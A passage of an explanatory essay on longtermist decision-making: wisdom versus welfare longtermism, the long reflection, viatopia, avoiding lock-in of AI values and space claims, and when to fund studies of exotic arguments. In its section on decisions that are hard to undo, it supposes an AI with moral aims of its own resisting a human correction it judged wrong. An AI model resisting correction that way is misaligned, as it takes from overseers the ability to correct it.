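Carlsmith thinks that people who take exotic arguments seriously will often still want humanity to become much wiser and more capable, as many longtermists do. Such a civilization could work out whether acausal influence or infinite payoffs matter, and would be better able to act on the answer. He calls this outlook *wisdom longtermism* because it values the future for what people will understand, whereas *welfare longtermism* values it for how well they will live.

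The two outlooks can lead to different choices about risk. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible should prefer a one-in-ten-million chance of a billion galaxies to one galaxy for certain, because the gamble's expected value is a hundred galaxies. Carlsmith suggests that someone who mainly wants a wise and reasonably well-resourced civilization might take the single galaxy. He admits that he can't rigorously show why this aim is better than its rivals, such as converting people to whichever religion promises the largest heaven. He also wonders whether it is suspicious that such strange premises lead back to an aim that already looked good on ordinary grounds.

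Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that this could be worth spending many centuries on. By Bostrom's reasoning, a thousand-year delay would lose only about a millionth of the future's value. People alive today would lose much more if the delay held back medicine.

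Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that a free society could hold a long reflection. At 3% growth a year, the economy would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, so people would transform the world while still deciding what to do with it. Preventing this might require bans on AI development and space settlement. If the long reflection just means the debate that democracies already have, they can't see what the proposal adds. An AI system could perhaps do all the thinking in an hour, but society would then have to either impose its conclusions on everyone or treat them as one more contribution to public debate, where they might persuade few people.

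MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines *viatopia* as a society well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Society can work towards this by reducing the risk of catastrophe, keeping many futures possible and helping people reflect on their values, just as travellers lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground before they know where they should end up.

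The formal definition of viatopia requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of the best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib object that this threshold could favour a reckless plan. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, while liberal institutions would certainly create one worth 45%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation, but it is the only plan that could produce a viatopia. The director can avoid this problem by valuing each improvement in society's prospects rather than aiming for a threshold.

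She also can't assume that a capable civilization will reflect well. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a 2026 essay, says that people might defer to superintelligent AI moral philosophers, but that this is far from guaranteed. MacAskill told Wiblin in February 2026 that a single ruler would be less likely to reflect well, because people tend to improve their values through contact with others. So someone who wants to leave exotic questions to the future has a reason to care how widely people share power.

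### When there may be no successors

Carlsmith gives two cases in which waiting for wiser descendants could be a mistake. One is that we live in a simulation, and the other is that the vast majority of civilizations at our stage never reach technological maturity. These cases are awkward for him because he prefers SIA, which he thinks favours both hypotheses.

Postponing a decision matters more for some arguments than for others. If Hanson is right that we should live more for today because our simulation may end soon, nobody can follow his advice later on our behalf. A director who postpones her decision on it has in effect rejected it. By contrast, a later civilization could still act on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and could probably do so better than she can.

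If most civilizations fail at our stage, the first task is to avoid failing, which the director's existing budget already supports. Leaving the question to successors can be worthwhile even if they probably won't exist. Suppose a wiser civilization could do a thousand times as much good with the same money as the director can now. Saving the money for that civilization is better if the chance that it exists and uses the money well is above one in a thousand. This comparison treats the director as a single copy, so she needs Tomasik's calculation instead if she counts all her copies.

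### Decisions that are hard to undo

Each year the director can change how she splits her money between extinction and alignment, so a mistake misdirects only one year's money before she can correct it. Some decisions about AI may last much longer, such as which values developers train into powerful systems.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that an AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct itself, while one with slightly wrong moral values will probably try to preserve them. He would like AI systems to be uncertain about morality and to want to do whatever is right. Such a system could later accept or reject ECL on its merits, while one trained to treat distant agents' values as irrelevant might never reconsider that view.

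He expects companies to prefer systems that make predictable judgements and avoid controversy. He also sees a trade-off with *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Corrigibility keeps options open too, if the people in charge are willing to change their minds. An AI with moral aims of its own might resist a correction it considered wrong, even when the people correcting it were right.

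MacAskill told Wiblin that the way companies shape the character of today's AI systems could set a precedent for superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans). He would follow the example of the US Constitutional Convention, which settled how Americans would make decisions and left later generations room to experiment. A developer following this advice could leave open whether a cosmic host exists, and would avoid training a system to treat either answer as settled.

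Binding commitments raise a similar problem, because governments might use advanced AI to enforce them indefinitely. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. A deadline based on computation would matter if AI systems could change society more in one year than people used to in a century. He cites as a precedent Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

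But an expiry date may not be enough. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes *lock-in escape velocity*, in which leaders who entrench their power for a short time use that time to entrench it for longer. A world government with a 20-year mandate might ensure that nobody could refuse to renew it. Goldstein and Salib think people who fear this pay too little attention to institutions. They point out that a leading argument that lock-in could be permanent depends on an institution having uncontested military and economic dominance, which none has ever had. They also argue that elections, individual rights and the separation of powers are designed to prevent such dominance. The director therefore has a reason to support those safeguards, but they protect less well if one company or country gains a large lead.

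Rules for claiming resources in space could have the longest-lasting effects. Almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system, and MacAskill fears that whoever reaches them first will keep them. He thinks large-scale settlement may start only a few years after people realize it is near. One of his proposals is a clause in new space laws that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. The clause would have few downsides today, and it would give people time to consider what aliens might do with the space.

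Goldstein and Salib reply that first claims need not determine who benefits in the end. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Goldstein and Salib expect trade and new inventions to weaken early owners in space too, and they prefer clear property rights to common ownership. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which the distribution of wealth before advanced AI determines permanent rights over cosmic resources. Trade could move those resources to people who value them more, but only if those people already have something to offer in exchange.

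Some advantages in space may come well before anyone leaves the solar system. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, described in its *ForeWord* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once the Starship rocket is flying. They consider whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space. Leaving everyone free to settle space also carries risks. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a future of "galactic anarchy", in which people set up whatever societies they like and no common government keeps the peace. The remedy in its subtitle, superintelligent surveillance, might be just as hard to undo.

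### What a study is worth

Suppose a study of an exotic argument costs 1 unit. If the argument is true, the study has a 60% chance of showing it, and acting on the result would gain 30 units. At 5% credence in the argument, the study's expected benefit is 0.9 units (0.05 × 0.6 × 30), slightly less than it costs. At 10%, the expected benefit is 1.8 units, so the study is worth funding. The break-even credence is about 5.6%.

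These figures leave out false alarms. Suppose the study also supports 10% of false arguments, and acting on a false argument loses 10 units. The table compares acting without a study to acting on a study's result. The last column shows how much the study improves on the better of acting at once and doing nothing, before subtracting the study's cost.

| Credence in the argument | Expected gain from acting at once | Expected gain with a study | Value of the study |
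|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 40% | 6 | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A study has no value to a decision-maker if no result would change what she does. If her credence starts at 5%, a positive result raises it to only 24%, just below the 25% at which acting becomes worthwhile. If it starts at 50%, she should act even after a negative result. The study is worth its cost only if her credence starts between about 11% and 38%.

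Delay lowers the study's value further. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone else makes the decision irreversibly. A study worth 1.8 units if it were instant is then worth about 1.15 if it takes two years and 0.92 if it takes three. But if ten funders of the director's size could use the result, its total value would be ten times as high. She may therefore be right to share the cost of a study that she shouldn't fund alone.

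A 60% chance of detecting a true argument is probably too high for a study in philosophy. A competition's worth of critiques barely changed the views of the judges of DiGiovanni's argument. If the chance were 20%, she would break even at about 17% credence, even ignoring false alarms.

### How AI progress changes the timing

Rapid AI progress leaves less time for such studies. James Tillman argues in ForeWord that the most impressive AI capabilities are likely to advance faster. His reason is that some models' results now keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they did in training. A model whose longest chain of reasoning in training was 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) might do better with a million or even a billion. A company could then spend heavily on one important problem, such as finding more efficient ways to train AI, without first paying for many training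 tasks of the same size. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master building such models only in the past year, and perhaps only for some fields.

Tillman expects the benefits to extend further where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. Partial progress in philosophy seems hard to recognize. If so, AI could bring forward decisions about its own values and about space before it can help much with the philosophical questions behind them. The delay before it can help may be short, because Tillman expects the benefits to spread as AI systems get better at judging subtle differences in quality.

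AI already helps some philosophers. MacAskill told Wiblin that ChatGPT Pro had enormously improved his work in formal analytic philosophy. He used it to formalize mathematical parts of a theory that were beyond his training. The theory, called the *saturation view*, holds that additional copies of the same type of life add less and less value, so it bears directly on Tomasik's practice of adding up a good deed's effects across simulated copies.

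Other philosophers are more doubtful. Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) presents Dan Kaufman's response to academics who are embracing AI in their research. Daily Nous' *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) introduces a specialized research tool by two philosophers and warns that general chatbots may draw on odd or imaginary sources. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an older essay, reports that simulated debates between language models mostly repeated clichés. It also warns that people who say AI will never be able to do something often have to correct themselves within months.

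These accounts describe different tasks. A philosopher can have a proof or a reference checked, but has no comparable way to check whether a premise about alien values is plausible. An AI that is good at defending premises could therefore make studies much cheaper but less reliable. Suppose it cuts the cost of the director's study to 0.1 units but raises the rate of false alarms from 10% to 30%. At 10% credence, a positive result would raise her credence to only 18%. That is still too low for her to act on the argument, so the study would have no value to her, however little it cost.

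In a 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests that donors prepare to buy large amounts of research done by AI on the biggest strategic questions, once it is good enough. He also suggests gathering high-quality data for evaluating conceptual reasoning, which could make such research possible sooner. The director could contribute by collecting arguments with known flaws and measuring how many of the flaws an AI system finds. If she expects a reliable study to cost a tenth as much next year, she can postpone it and spend this year's money on keeping the decision open.

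Another response is to slow AI progress. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would want to slow a very rapid *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems greatly accelerate AI research. Each may fear that the other will race ahead in secret, but he thinks spying would make this hard to hide, so each could respond to what the other did. A country with a large lead could also slow down without being overtaken. But relying on one leading country could concentrate power, and so close off choices that the delay was supposed to protect.

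### What organizations do now

The EA Forum page *Forethought* describes the organization as a nonprofit that studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Much of Forethought's recent work concerns keeping options open or improving decisions. The forum lists 2026 posts on AI character, AI systems that avoid large risks and using AI to help people reason. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* also lists articles on the saturation view, preparing for advanced AI and moral public goods. The moral public goods article includes ECL as one possible route to cooperation, but the case for most of the other work doesn't depend on ECL.

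The Center on Long-Term Risk has moved on from ECL. None of Coefficient Giving's worldviews is based on simulations, aliens or acausal influence, although its AI safety grants may serve some of the same goals. MacAskill credits Anthropic with hiring people to work on AI welfare and urges other AI companies to do the same. Wiblin describes Anthropic as trying to give Claude a moral character that will challenge a user's framing of a question. Both decisions could influence how later systems treat others, and companies can make them without any view about the wider universe.

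### Research, hedges and full commitment

The director can compare her options for the alien argument under the same assumption about diminishing returns as before. The table shows how much each response gains or loses compared with keeping 40 units each for extinction and alignment. It assumes that the study uses 1 unit, detects a true argument 60% of the time and raises no false alarms.

| Response | If Riché is right | If he is wrong | Expected gain at 10% credence | Expected gain at 20% credence |
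|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 3 units to alignment | +2.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Pay for a study, then move 24 units if it supports him | +7.4 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Move 24 units at once | +14 | −16 | −13 | −10 |

Moving 3 units captures a fifth of the possible gain while risking about 1% of the possible loss. The first units moved do the most good if Riché is right, and they do little harm if he is wrong because the two budgets stay nearly equal. At 20% credence, the study is better still if the director has time for it. Moving all 24 units at once beats the even split only if her credence is above about 53%.

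A hedge is most useful when it keeps open a decision that someone else might make permanently. Examples include an expiry date in an AI treaty, a condition on travel beyond the solar system and training that leaves an AI willing to reconsider its values. All three could be worthwhile even if every exotic argument is false. But a hedge can become a commitment if it creates jobs, laws or interest groups that depend on it, so the director should decide in advance when she will end it.

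A decision-maker has probably waited too long if governments or AI developers are about to make a lasting decision and she has neither studied it nor asked them to keep it open. Another sign is that she keeps commissioning research that no longer changes her credence in the argument. If she can't name a finding that would make her act, she is rejecting the argument while calling her decision research. Planning to leave the question to wiser successors is also inconsistent if she does nothing to help them come into existence.

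A funder has probably moved too soon if nobody outside the group that developed the argument has tried to refute it, or if recent objections keep reversing its conclusion about what to do. She should also worry if she can't undo the action, or if it removes protection from people alive today to serve a theory that might look different in a year. Before making a large grant, she can ask what she would lose by giving a tenth of it now and deciding on the rest after the next review. If no one else is about to close off the option, and the project can start with a tenth of the money, she has little reason to commit the rest yet.
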